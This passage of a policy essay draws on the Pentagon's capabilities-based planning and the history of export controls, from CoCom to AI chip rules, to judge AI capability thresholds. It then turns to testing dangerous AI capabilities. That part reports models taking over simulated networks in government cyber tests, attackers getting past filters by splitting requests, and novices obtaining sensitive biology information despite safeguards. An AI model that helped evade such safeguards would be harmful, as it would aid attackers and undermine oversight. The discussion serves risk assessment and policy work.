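The Department of Defense, then led by Donald Rumsfeld, had largely completed its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) before the attacks of 11 September, though the report is dated 30 September. The department defined a capabilities-based model as one that focuses more on "how an adversary might fight than who the adversary ..." or where they would fight. It reasoned that nobody could know which country or group would threaten the United States decades later, but that planners could anticipate the weapons and tactics an enemy might use.

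In practice the change was modest. The department still wanted to be able to fight in two theatres at overlapping times, and it kept the same number of divisions, aircraft carriers and fighter squadrons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The QDR Goes to War* (2001) reports that Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought the review "full of decisions deferred". Officials had been looking for cuts but stopped after the attacks.

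The department presented the attacks as confirmation of its approach. They did confirm it loosely, since a small group had used surprise against a much stronger country. But the review's warning about "surprise, deception, and asymmetric warfare" was too general to guide decisions about what to buy or guard. The review also made defending the homeland the military's first task, yet Flournoy (2006) found in *Did the Pentagon Get the Quadrennial Defense Review Right?* that officials never worked out in any detail what forces this required.

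### Davis's method

Davis described a procedure planners could use to apply the idea. They start with a long list of possible conflicts. His own list ranged from a North Korean invasion of the South to attacks on drug lords in Latin America, and left some enemies unnamed. For each conflict, they vary the details that could change the result, such as the amount of warning, the quality of allies and the size of the enemy force. They choose a task that matters in many conflicts and a way to measure success at it. Then they test possible purchases across all the variations, see where each works or fails, and choose among them within a budget.

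A small example, with invented costs and forces, uses one of Davis's tasks: stopping an invading army from the air. The measure is how far the army gets:

distance = speed × (days lost to air defences + vehicles to destroy ÷ vehicles destroyed per day)

Suppose the air force has 100 aircraft, which spend the first five days dealing with the army's air defences. After that, each destroys four vehicles a day. A small army stops after losing 1,000 vehicles, and a large one after losing 3,000. A slow army covers 35 km a day and a fast one 70 km. The small, slow army advances for five days and then for another two and a half while the aircraft destroy 1,000 vehicles, so it covers 263 km.

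The planner wants to stop the army within 200 km and can buy 100 more aircraft, better bombs that double each aircraft's kills, or missiles that cut the delay from five days to one.

| Purchase | Cost | Small, slow army | Small, fast army | Large, slow army | Large, fast army |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 263 km | 525 km | 438 km | 875 km |
| 100 more aircraft | $10 billion | 219 km | 438 km | 306 km | 613 km |
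| Better bombs | $2 billion | 219 km | 438 km | 306 km | 613 km |
| Missiles against air defences | $3 billion | 123 km | 245 km | 298 km | 595 km |
| Bombs and missiles | $5 billion | 79 km | 158 km | 166 km | 333 km |

The aircraft cost five times as much as the bombs and do no more, and neither alone meets the goal against any of the four armies. The bombs and missiles together meet it against three. Davis's fuller model, which also counted aircraft arriving during the war, gave a similar result. Only a combination of improvements could meet his goal of 100 km, about the depth of Kuwait.

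A planner who considered only one scenario might have chosen badly. Suppose the scenario was a large, slow army whose air defences would last only a day. The bombs alone would stop that army at 166 km, so the planner would spend $2 billion and consider the problem solved. If the air defences then lasted five days, the army would advance 306 km. Davis found it ironic that people called the Pentagon's scenarios worst cases when they often contained very optimistic assumptions.

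Comparing purchases for different tasks is harder. Davis suggested a scorecard that weights each goal, and acknowledged that the weights were a matter of judgement. In his illustration, which also used made-up values, a $50 million package of small bombs scored 6.2 out of 10, the same as a $600 million extra squadron of F-22 fighters. Existing forces scored 5.0.

### How much is enough

The example names no country, but someone still had to choose the numbers. Even with the bombs and missiles, the large, fast army advances 333 km. Adding the 100 aircraft would cut that to about 200 km and cost another $10 billion. Whether to spend the money depends on whether any country has such an army or could soon build one.

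Lamb and colleagues criticized capabilities-based planning in general, arguing that planners who ignore real threats cannot judge how much of a capability is enough or which one to buy first. Some supporters wanted to test forces against hundreds of scenarios and buy whatever helped in the most cases. Lamb and colleagues objected that this would give a minor conflict the same weight as a war the country could not risk losing.

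They also doubted that an enemy's methods are easier to predict than its identity. In the 1990s the United States had considered attacking terrorist bases in Afghanistan, and Iraq was an obvious potential opponent. But many people expected the Taliban to quickly turn to guerrilla war rather than try to hold the cities, and expected Saddam Hussein to use chemical or biological weapons. Both predictions were wrong in the opening campaigns.

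The essay in USNI News adds that a weapon's value depends on where the enemy is. A short-range stealth fighter would have been very useful in Europe in 1990, where NATO had plenty of protected airfields. Against China, the essay argues, only Okinawa would work as a base for such a fighter, and Chinese missiles could destroy that base. A planner who listed "stealthy fighter" as a capability without considering geography would miss this.

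Davis had already answered part of this criticism. He called the contrast with threat-based planning a red herring, because capabilities-based planners worry about threats too. He wrote that nobody seriously proposed spending nearly $400 billion a year to insure against the abstract possibility of a threat. He objected to relying on one or two fixed scenarios, and he included named enemies among his test cases. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise found that the fault in earlier analysis was "more the point scenarios than use of threats".

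This defends Davis's method well, but it defends the department's slogan less well, because the slogan encouraged people to treat threats and capabilities as alternatives. Lamb and colleagues say this confusion delayed work on the scenarios the method needed. By 2005 they thought most people accepted that planners should consider many more threats and give more weight to the serious ones. Flournoy wanted to blend the two approaches, using dozens of scenarios in different combinations.

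### The return to named adversaries

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made it harder to justify giving priority to unnamed future enemies. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, compared the Pentagon to someone who buys flood insurance while their hilltop house is on fire. Robert Gates, who followed Rumsfeld as defense secretary, had struggled to get troops the equipment they needed. In July 2009 he told a Chicago audience that the department should measure its capabilities against "the real threats posed by real-world adversaries" (Quigley, *Defense Department must end business as usual, Gates says*).

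Gates's main example was the F-22, an expensive stealth fighter. He thought it made sense in only one or two possible wars, against an enemy with very advanced fighters, and he wanted to stop at 187 aircraft. He mocked its supporters for finding ever more uses for it, including chasing Somali pirates. A capability that isn't tied to a particular enemy is easy to defend this way, because someone can always imagine another use for it. The Air Force Association's *AFA Rebuttal to Sec Gates' Speech* (2009) argued that 187 was chosen to fit the budget and that the military requirement was 243.

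Gates supported his case by forecasting that China would have no comparable fighters by 2020 and only a handful by 2025. China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. His error doesn't prove that the United States needed more F-22s, but it shows that a planner can identify the right adversary and still badly misjudge what it will be able to do.

The Air Force Association's Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the capabilities approach by listing wars and attacks that had surprised threat-based planners. But two of its examples, the Iraqi insurgency and the Taliban's revival, happened after the Pentagon switched to capabilities-based planning in 2001, so they count at least as much against that approach. The magazine, too, recommended a mixture of the two.

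The January 2018 National Defense Strategy ranked long-term competition with China and Russia above terrorism. Jim Mattis, who signed it as Secretary of Defense, had suggested as a general in 2009 that moving away from named threats might have reduced public support for the military. The 2022 strategy called China the "pacing challenge", the rival the department measures itself against, and the January 2026 strategy ranked deterring China second, after defending the American homeland.

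The capabilities approach lasted longer in the department's procedures. In 2003 officials built the system for approving new weapons around gaps in capability, and the department did not order it closed until August 2025. Its replacement starts from a ranked list of military problems, which is close to what Davis had recommended.

The Pentagon never based most of its purchases on either method, so its experience is better evidence of the weaknesses in each argument than of which method produces better forces. The Congressional Research Service found that the reviews up to 2010 had greatly changed how the department described threats, but that the 2010 review planned only minimal changes to the forces themselves. Flournoy described the 2006 review as ending in "budget-driven horse trading".

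### What carries over to AI rules

Few if any writers on AI misuse have drawn on the Pentagon's planning debate, although it bears on how to set a capability threshold. Toner instead used nuclear nonproliferation as a comparison, Egan and Heim used banking, and Stelling and colleagues used aviation and nuclear power.

Whoever sets a threshold needs an attacker in mind, just as anyone using Davis's method needs some estimate of real armies. OpenAI's biological threshold is based on whether a model gives novices meaningful help, so evaluators know whom to recruit for a test and what result should worry them. The resulting safeguards can still apply to every user. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is not tied to any kind of attacker, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether it is too high or too low.

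Varying the assumptions matters for AI too. Suppose a developer tests a filter only on amateurs who ask openly for attack code, and the filter stops 99% of them. A professional who splits the work into harmless-looking requests might still succeed half the time. A developer who relied on the 99% figure would make the same mistake as the planner who assumed that air defences would last a day.

Defence planners choose their own side's forces, and what they buy for one war often helps in another. Davis's clearest example was military transport, which planners always expected to use in a vast range of circumstances. A regulator, however, limits other people's access to a model, and those people bear the burden. If the feared attack was never likely, their loss has usually brought no benefit.

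Planners also have to choose because their budget is limited, but regulators have no such limit. In a version of the earlier example, a filter that costs each of a million users $5 in lost usefulness costs them $5 million in total, but that cost doesn't appear in any government budget. Ten filters, each against a different imagined attack, would cost users $50 million. Legislators would have to estimate that cost deliberately because the budget process wouldn't bring it to their attention.

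The Pentagon and AI companies also face different kinds of uncertainty about their enemies. Rumsfeld's planners were trying to guess who would threaten the United States decades later, because weapons take years to develop and stay in service for a long time. An AI company is deciding whether to give a customer an account today, and it can ask for a passport. That check may fail, but the difficulty of predicting enemies decades ahead is not a reason to skip it.

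The Pentagon's method fits best when a government is choosing defences, such as those built during the adaptation buffer. Offline backups help a hospital recover whether a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service has locked its files. A health ministry could list many kinds of attack and estimate how many days of treatment each would disrupt. It could then compare backups, extra engineers and faster patching within the same budget. To set that budget, it would still need to know something about who is attacking hospitals and how often.

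## What the history of export controls shows

Export controls are a closer precedent for AI rules than the Pentagon's planning is, because they restrict other people's access to technology. Since 1949, American officials have tried rules based on what a technology can do, rules based on who is expected to misuse it, and many mixtures of the two.

### CoCom and the Bucy report

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its controls depended on both the item and the destination. A machine tool needed approval if it was on CoCom's common list, which often gave performance limits, and the buyer was in a Communist country. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how CoCom met regularly in Paris and could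 stop a member's sale. CoCom treated the whole bloc as hostile, so officials did not have to judge the intentions of individual buyers there.

The controls seem to have helped. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences committee put the West's technological lead at five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The committee cited Pentagon estimates that free access to the denied technology would save the Soviet military up to $1 billion a year and force the United States to spend at least $7.3 billion to keep up. The Pentagon favoured strict controls, so its estimates may be too high. Central planning would also have held Soviet industry back even without CoCom.

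After studying airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, a Pentagon advisory panel found that know-how mattered far more than products, and thought CoCom's members were focusing on the wrong things. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report, after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. Taking apart a jet engine rarely teaches a country how to make another, but a country that buys a complete factory, with training, can make engines and then improve them. The panel warned that know-how, once released, "can neither be taken back nor controlled". Open model weights present the same problem.

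The Defense Science Board had little faith in screening buyers. It advised officials to judge a product by what it could do rather than by what the buyer promised to do with it, and to disregard those promises entirely when the export was know-how. But it still wanted officials to consider how advanced the receiving country was. They should refuse a technology that would be a leap for that country, and could approve one that was a small step beyond what it already had. This test is close to the idea of uplift because it considers how much a technology would add to the recipient's existing abilities.

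The panel wanted officials to concentrate on a few dangerous transfers and approve most product sales with little review. Congress later required the Pentagon to keep a list of militarily critical technologies, which *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* describes as "an ever-growing list of virtually every high technology known". Exporters bore most of the burden of each added item, and the Pentagon bore very little.

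Performance limits also depended on exporters describing their machines honestly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Soviet shipyard milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Its licence application described a simpler machine that CoCom allowed.

CoCom ended in 1994, after the Soviet collapse left its members unable to agree on whom to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, kept the common lists but dropped the veto, so each of its 33 original members, including Russia, decided for itself what to license. Members report refusals to each other, but McLoughlin and Fergusson note that nothing stops one member from making a sale that another has refused. The members therefore share a list based on what goods can do, but each sets its own rules about who may buy them.

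### Furnaces for Iraq

In 1990 an American company was about to ship four advanced industrial furnaces to Iraq, which said it wanted to make artificial limbs for war victims. The Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts* reports that the four together far exceeded that need. American officials thought the furnaces would have given Iraq a "Cadillac" production line for atomic bomb and missile parts. No export rule covered them, so the White House had to step in to stop the shipment, which the company had already crated. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that campaigns against the spread of weapons, blames this gap on CoCom's decision to drop controls on thirty categories of equipment on 1 July that year.

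That December President George H. W. Bush's administration announced "catch-all" controls to fill such gaps. An earlier version had covered nuclear weapons since the early 1980s, and the new one added missiles and chemical and biological weapons. As Nilsson (2000) explains in *"Catch All" Controls*, an exporter needs a licence for any item, however ordinary, if it knows or has reason to believe that the item will go into such a weapon, or if the government tells it so. The rule covers the more than 95% of American exports that were on no control list. Nilsson, who was a Commerce Department official, gives the example of a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer, an order the exporter is supposed to question.

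These controls cover both end use and end user, and they solved the problem of the unlisted furnace. They did less to stop officials from approving sensitive exports, which was a bigger failure. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* found that the Commerce Department had licensed more than $1.5 billion of such exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. These goods did need licences, and officials approved them after seeing who the buyer was and what it claimed to want. Sending more applications to the same officials helps only if they become more suspicious.

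Exporters complained that they couldn't tell which customers worried the government. The Entity List was meant to identify those customers, but the first name appeared only in February 1997. Odessey (1997) writes in *Commerce Department Names Names of Weapons Proliferators* that the first name took six years because intelligence agencies feared that publishing a name would reveal how they had learned about it, and diplomats feared offending the countries involved. The White House finally gave five agencies 14 days to vote on each name, and a majority would be enough to list it.

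The first two entries carried different restrictions. Exporters to Ben-Gurion University in Israel needed a licence only for computers within a certain performance range, so the restriction depended on both the computer's capability and the buyer. Exporters to Bharat Electronics in India needed a licence for everything. A Commerce official warned that the list was incomplete and that exporters still had to know their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which now keeps the list, says the grounds for adding a name have since widened from weapons programmes to anything contrary to American national security or foreign policy. In 2019 it added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on these wider grounds.

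### When is a computer controllable?

Export controls on high-performance computers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), calculated from its hardware. In 1991 the United States and Japan, the main makers, agreed to control exports of computers rated at 195 Mtops or more. By February 1994 the threshold had risen to 1,500 Mtops. That year the computer industry wanted it even higher, and the Commerce and Defense Departments soon commissioned a study.

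The result was a test for whether a control can work at all. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, begin with three premises. Some dangerous uses must need a powerful computer, some hostile country must be able to carry them out, and governments must be able to keep such computers from it. They then look for a limit that satisfies this condition:

best computer nobody can control < limit ≤ weakest computer a dangerous use needs

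If no number fits, the control has no purpose or no effect.

To find the lower bound, they considered a computer's size and price, how many units its makers had sold, how many dealers handled it and how easily an owner could add processors. Thousands of workstations that fit under a desk are harder to track than a few giant machines that the manufacturer has to install. They assumed that a popular model would become uncontrollable about two years after going on sale. They also counted what hostile countries could build themselves. By mid-1995 the lower bound was about 4,200 Mtops.

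Researchers asked American military users for the least powerful computer that could do each job. Many uses, including designing a basic nuclear weapon, needed less than 1,000 Mtops (million theoretical operations per second), so controls could no longer prevent them. Among the uses that controls could still affect, one group needed about 7,000 to 8,000 Mtops and included processing radar images and developing underwater sound sensors. Another group needed about 10,000 to 15,000 Mtops and included military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts.

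| Year | Floor (Mtops) | Uses at 7,000–8,000 | Uses at 10,000–15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | Controllable | Controllable |
| 1996 | 4,800 | Controllable | Controllable |
| 1997 | 7,600 | Mostly lost | Controllable |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | Lost | Lost |

In 1995 any limit between 4,200 and 7,000 would have met the test. Goodman and colleagues saw little reason to go above 7,000 yet, because that would give up control over several military uses for few extra sales. By 1997 a limit of 7,000 would be below the floor, and a new limit could control only the more demanding uses. They recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year.

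The computing power that uses require changes too. Better software lets a smaller machine do the same job, so the requirement for any given use tends to fall, while engineers invent new uses that need more. For example, processing radar images on board a drone as it surveyed a strip 50 km wide would take about 80,000 Mtops. A regulator can therefore keep control of the newest uses for a long time while losing control of older ones. Toner later drew the same distinction between frontier targets and fixed ones.

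### Four tiers and a rising limit

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports, with limits set in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Tier 1, which included most of Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2, which included much of Latin America and Africa, needed them above 10,000 Mtops. In tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit depended on the customer. Civilians could buy computers of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, but military buyers and weapons makers needed one from 2,000. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, could buy essentially nothing.

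The 7,000 limit fits the Stanford study, but the 2,000 limit is below the level the study called uncontrollable. Officials could not explain the lower limit, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits the government for Congress.

The split between civilian and military buyers relied on exporters to tell them apart. GAO found that in China exporters often couldn't do this without information that only the government had. A subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to illegally sending 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute through a dealer in Hong Kong. Congress responded in late 1997 by requiring exporters to give ten days' notice before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country, so that the government could object. American inspectors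 could visit a computer to check that it was still where the buyer had said, but they couldn't learn from the visit what it was calculating. China did not agree to visits until 1998.

The limits for tier 3 then rose very quickly.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (Mtops) | Military buyers (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
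| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so an ordinary office computer could exceed the 1996 limit meant to keep powerful computers from Chinese weapons designers.

Buyers could also link small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because people had built clusters of ordinary machines that reached about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the limit at the time. One Indian facility on the Entity List was advertising its own clusters. Clusters were harder to run than to build, and they could not do every job. A large one would not fit in a radar aircraft, for example. But a limit on each machine did little to stop a buyer who needed only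 the combined performance. In 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace Mtops with a different measure of performance, which still rated computers one at a time.

GAO had serious objections to the test as well as the limits. It said Goodman and colleagues had not proved that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable, and that their idea of "uncontrollable" depended partly on how much governments and companies were willing to spend on control. GAO's review found that American companies dominated the market, that the main foreign makers were in countries with similar controls, and that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops elsewhere without restriction. The Commerce Department answered that goods leak across borders no matter who makes them. Both could be right, but then the floor is partly a choice, because computers become harder to control when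 a government stops tracking them.

The study also never tested its second premise, about what hostile countries could do with the machines. A 1998 Energy Department study suggested that this premise mattered a lot. India and Pakistan had just tested nuclear weapons, and the test data made computers of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops more useful to them. The same computer could help a country that had such data but would add little for one that didn't, so no single performance limit was right for both.

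### Encryption

Until 1996 the US government classed most encryption software as a munition. It based export controls on a capability, the strength of the encryption. From 1992 companies could easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys. US intelligence agencies could presumably search that many. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find.

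Software companies sold products with strong encryption at home and weaker versions abroad. In 1995 a French researcher used computers at his work to break a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At about 90 billion keys a second, the machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds, but it would have needed about a hundred billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

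Strong encryption was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread over the internet. Customs investigated him for three years without bringing charges. The State Department refused permission to export a disk of encryption code, even though it let anyone export a printed book containing the same code. By the controllability test, no strength of encryption could be controlled, because any competent programmer could write unbreakable encryption from published descriptions.

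In 1996 the US government moved commercial encryption to the ordinary export list. For a time it let companies export 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover them, but few customers wanted recoverable keys. Courts were also hearing arguments that computer code was protected speech, and online shops needed security. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to almost every country after a technical review. Most of the remaining restrictions applied to particular recipients, such as embargoed countries and, for some products, foreign governments.

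The controls had an effect. For years, many foreigners used weak encryption because it came with their browser. Some of the harm appeared much later. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed. The victims included Americans the rule was supposed to protect.

### Hacking tools

In 2011 and 2012, activists and researchers discovered that European companies had sold surveillance software to governments that used it against dissidents. One of these companies was Gamma, whose FinFisher program was found on the computers of Bahraini activists. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement responded in December 2013 by adding "intrusion software" to their export control list.

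The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement defined intrusion software by what it does: it avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. They controlled the tools for creating, delivering and commanding this software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because doing so would have made criminals of people whose computers were infected with it.

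A security researcher who finds a flaw in a browser writes much the same code as an attacker would, to prove that the flaw is real. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules on intrusion software that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Google said that it might need tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discussed flaws with colleagues and outside researchers worldwide. If a researcher in Germany found a flaw in American software, an American might have had to wait for a licence before explaining the details back to her. The department received more than 250 comments, nearly all hostile, and withdrew the proposal.

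In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted knowledge shared to report flaws or respond to attacks. The United States put its controls into effect in March 2022, with a broad exception that depends on the recipient. An American company can send a testing tool to a bank in France without a licence, but generally not to the Saudi interior ministry. The exception does not apply to any recipient if the company has reason to know that they will use the tool on systems without the owners' permission.

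That rule is much narrower than the 2015 one and closer to the original complaint, which was about the governments buying the software. But it stops a sale only if officials refuse to license it. Italy had the 2013 controls in force when it gave Hacking Team, another surveillance company, a broad export licence, which it revoked only in 2016. In November 2021 the United States put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on the Entity List, which made it hard for NSO to buy American technology but did not directly stop it from selling its own.

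### AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it crossed two limits at once: a score of 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale of processing power, and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The second limit made some sense, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

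Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers two legal alternatives, first the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links between chips, and then the H800, a similar version of the H100. On 17 October 2023 the US government dropped the limit on links, so a performance score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added lower limits that took account of a chip's area, to cover small chips that buyers might combine. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new rules.

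| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free |

Nvidia's H20 chip scored 32 points below 2,400, one of the lower limits in the export controls. It was slow at the arithmetic that dominates training but had fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model. Nvidia was obeying the law. When a limit is published, engineers know exactly what they may sell, and they will usually build right up to it.

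The year between the two rules mattered. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. But the controls may still have limited the company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for DeepSeek than money.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have divided the world into tiers again, with few restrictions for 18 close allies, limits for most other countries, and a near-ban for China and others under an arms embargo. The 1996 tiers had limited each machine, but the new rule would have capped the total for most countries in the middle tier at about 50,000 H100s' worth over three years, with extra allowances for approved data-centre companies. This would have partly fixed the weakness GAO had found in 2000, since linking machines together does not change the total.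 But each buyer could still have ordered up to about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, and those orders would not have counted towards the cap.

The rule would also have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, as well as the weights of a private model if a stronger open one existed. The officials had in effect adopted the Stanford test, using the best open model as the threshold for control.

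Chip makers and several allied governments objected to the Diffusion Rule, especially governments in the middle tier, whose buyers would have needed permission because of their location. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same document that restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips. The episode shows how much resistance a worldwide rule meets when it burdens allies as well as rivals, but it provides no evidence about whether caps on countries work, because nobody enforced the rule.

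### The pattern and its exceptions

In most of these cases, officials began with a limit on what a product could do. When the product became cheaper or easier to copy, they raised the limit or dropped it. The restrictions that remained were usually on particular recipients. This had happened to encryption controls by 2000 and to controls on hacking tools by 2022. The catch-all controls arose from the same difficulty, because Iraq could use ordinary goods that nobody could sensibly ban.

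How long a performance limit lasted depended mostly on who could supply the technology. Most of the world's advanced manufacturers were in CoCom countries. Governments could control supercomputers while only a handful of American and Japanese companies made them, but not once workstations matched their performance. Encryption was harder to control because producing it didn't require a factory. AI chips are more like the early supercomputers, because so few companies can make them, while model weights are more like encryption once someone has published them. By the Stanford test, a control meant to keep the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview from attackers was workable in April 2026. By August it was largely unworkable, if GLM-5.3 is as capable as Anthropic found. A control on GPT-6 Cyber can still pass the test.

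In August 2000 the US government moved away from regulating computer exports by type of buyer. It abolished the separate limit for military buyers in tier 3, the group of countries that included China, and kept a single performance limit. For four years it had tried to distinguish civilian from military buyers in China and had often failed. The Bucy report had advised officials in 1976 not to rely on buyers' promises, for much the same reason.

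Governments also sometimes raise limits on a technology before it is widely available. The government justified raising the limit to 190,000 Mtops in 2002 by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be widely available. According to IT World Canada, GAO later found that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a server. GAO thought officials had relied too heavily on evidence from the computer industry, which wanted the higher limit.

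Limits on AI chips moved in the opposite direction at first, and were tighter in 2023 than in 2022. But in January 2026 the government agreed to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's processing score. No Chinese company was mass-producing a chip as good, so the controllability test did not require the change. The administration made it because it wanted the sales.

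## Whether dangerous capabilities can be measured in time

Export officials could calculate a computer's speed from its hardware before anyone switched it on, but nobody can calculate an AI model's capabilities from its design. A developer has to train the model, test it and interpret the scores. A capability rule helps only if this is done before the harm occurs.

### Why a test score is a minimum

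A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw it out. Clearer instructions can raise its score, as can tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and extra training on similar tasks can raise it further. According to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Attackers can keep experimenting for as long as they have access.

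Models also do better when they can work for longer. In April 2026 the UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step network attack, The Last Ones. The Decoder reports that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Scores were still rising at that limit, so AISI expected more tokens to raise them further.

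In May AISI reported on a later version of the same model, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, and two identical models could easily score three and six. But the later version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that simulation before. A rule that required tests only when a developer announced a new model would have missed the improvement.

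Even an accurate success rate can mislead, because the risk also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. But an attacker may get only one attempt against a company that would notice the first failed attack.

Testers can also miss what a model can do with other software if they test only the model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents make specialised biological design tools more accessible to novices and let experts try out far more designs.

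### The bare model and the deployed system

On an ordinary OpenAI account, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced attack requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber handled. Testing only that account would mainly have measured OpenAI's safeguards rather than what the underlying model could be trained to do.

A capability threshold should refer to what a model can do with its safeguards off and testers trying hard to get its best performance. Users can get past safeguards, anyone who steals the model can remove some of them, and filters on customers' accounts do not restrain a developer's own agents.

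If tests of the bare model show strong dangerous capabilities, the developer should have to add safeguards. Tests of the deployed system are still necessary to show whether those safeguards are good enough for general release. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so only the bare model's results stay relevant for long.

### Trials with novices in biology

An AI agent can carry out a whole cyberattack in a simulation, but a person still has to do most laboratory work, so researchers have to test people to find out whether a model helps them. Early trials covered only planning. One of them, a RAND study using models from summer 2023, found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without the models.

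*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, conducted in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

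Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also completed almost every intermediate step, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

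Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. It is decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult written and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models of a similar generation were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the models alone often did better still. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

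*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that bad advice, not only a lack of hands-on skill, helped explain the gap. One of Hong's tasks required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the laboratory work look very hard. The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested the right pieces along with wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked.

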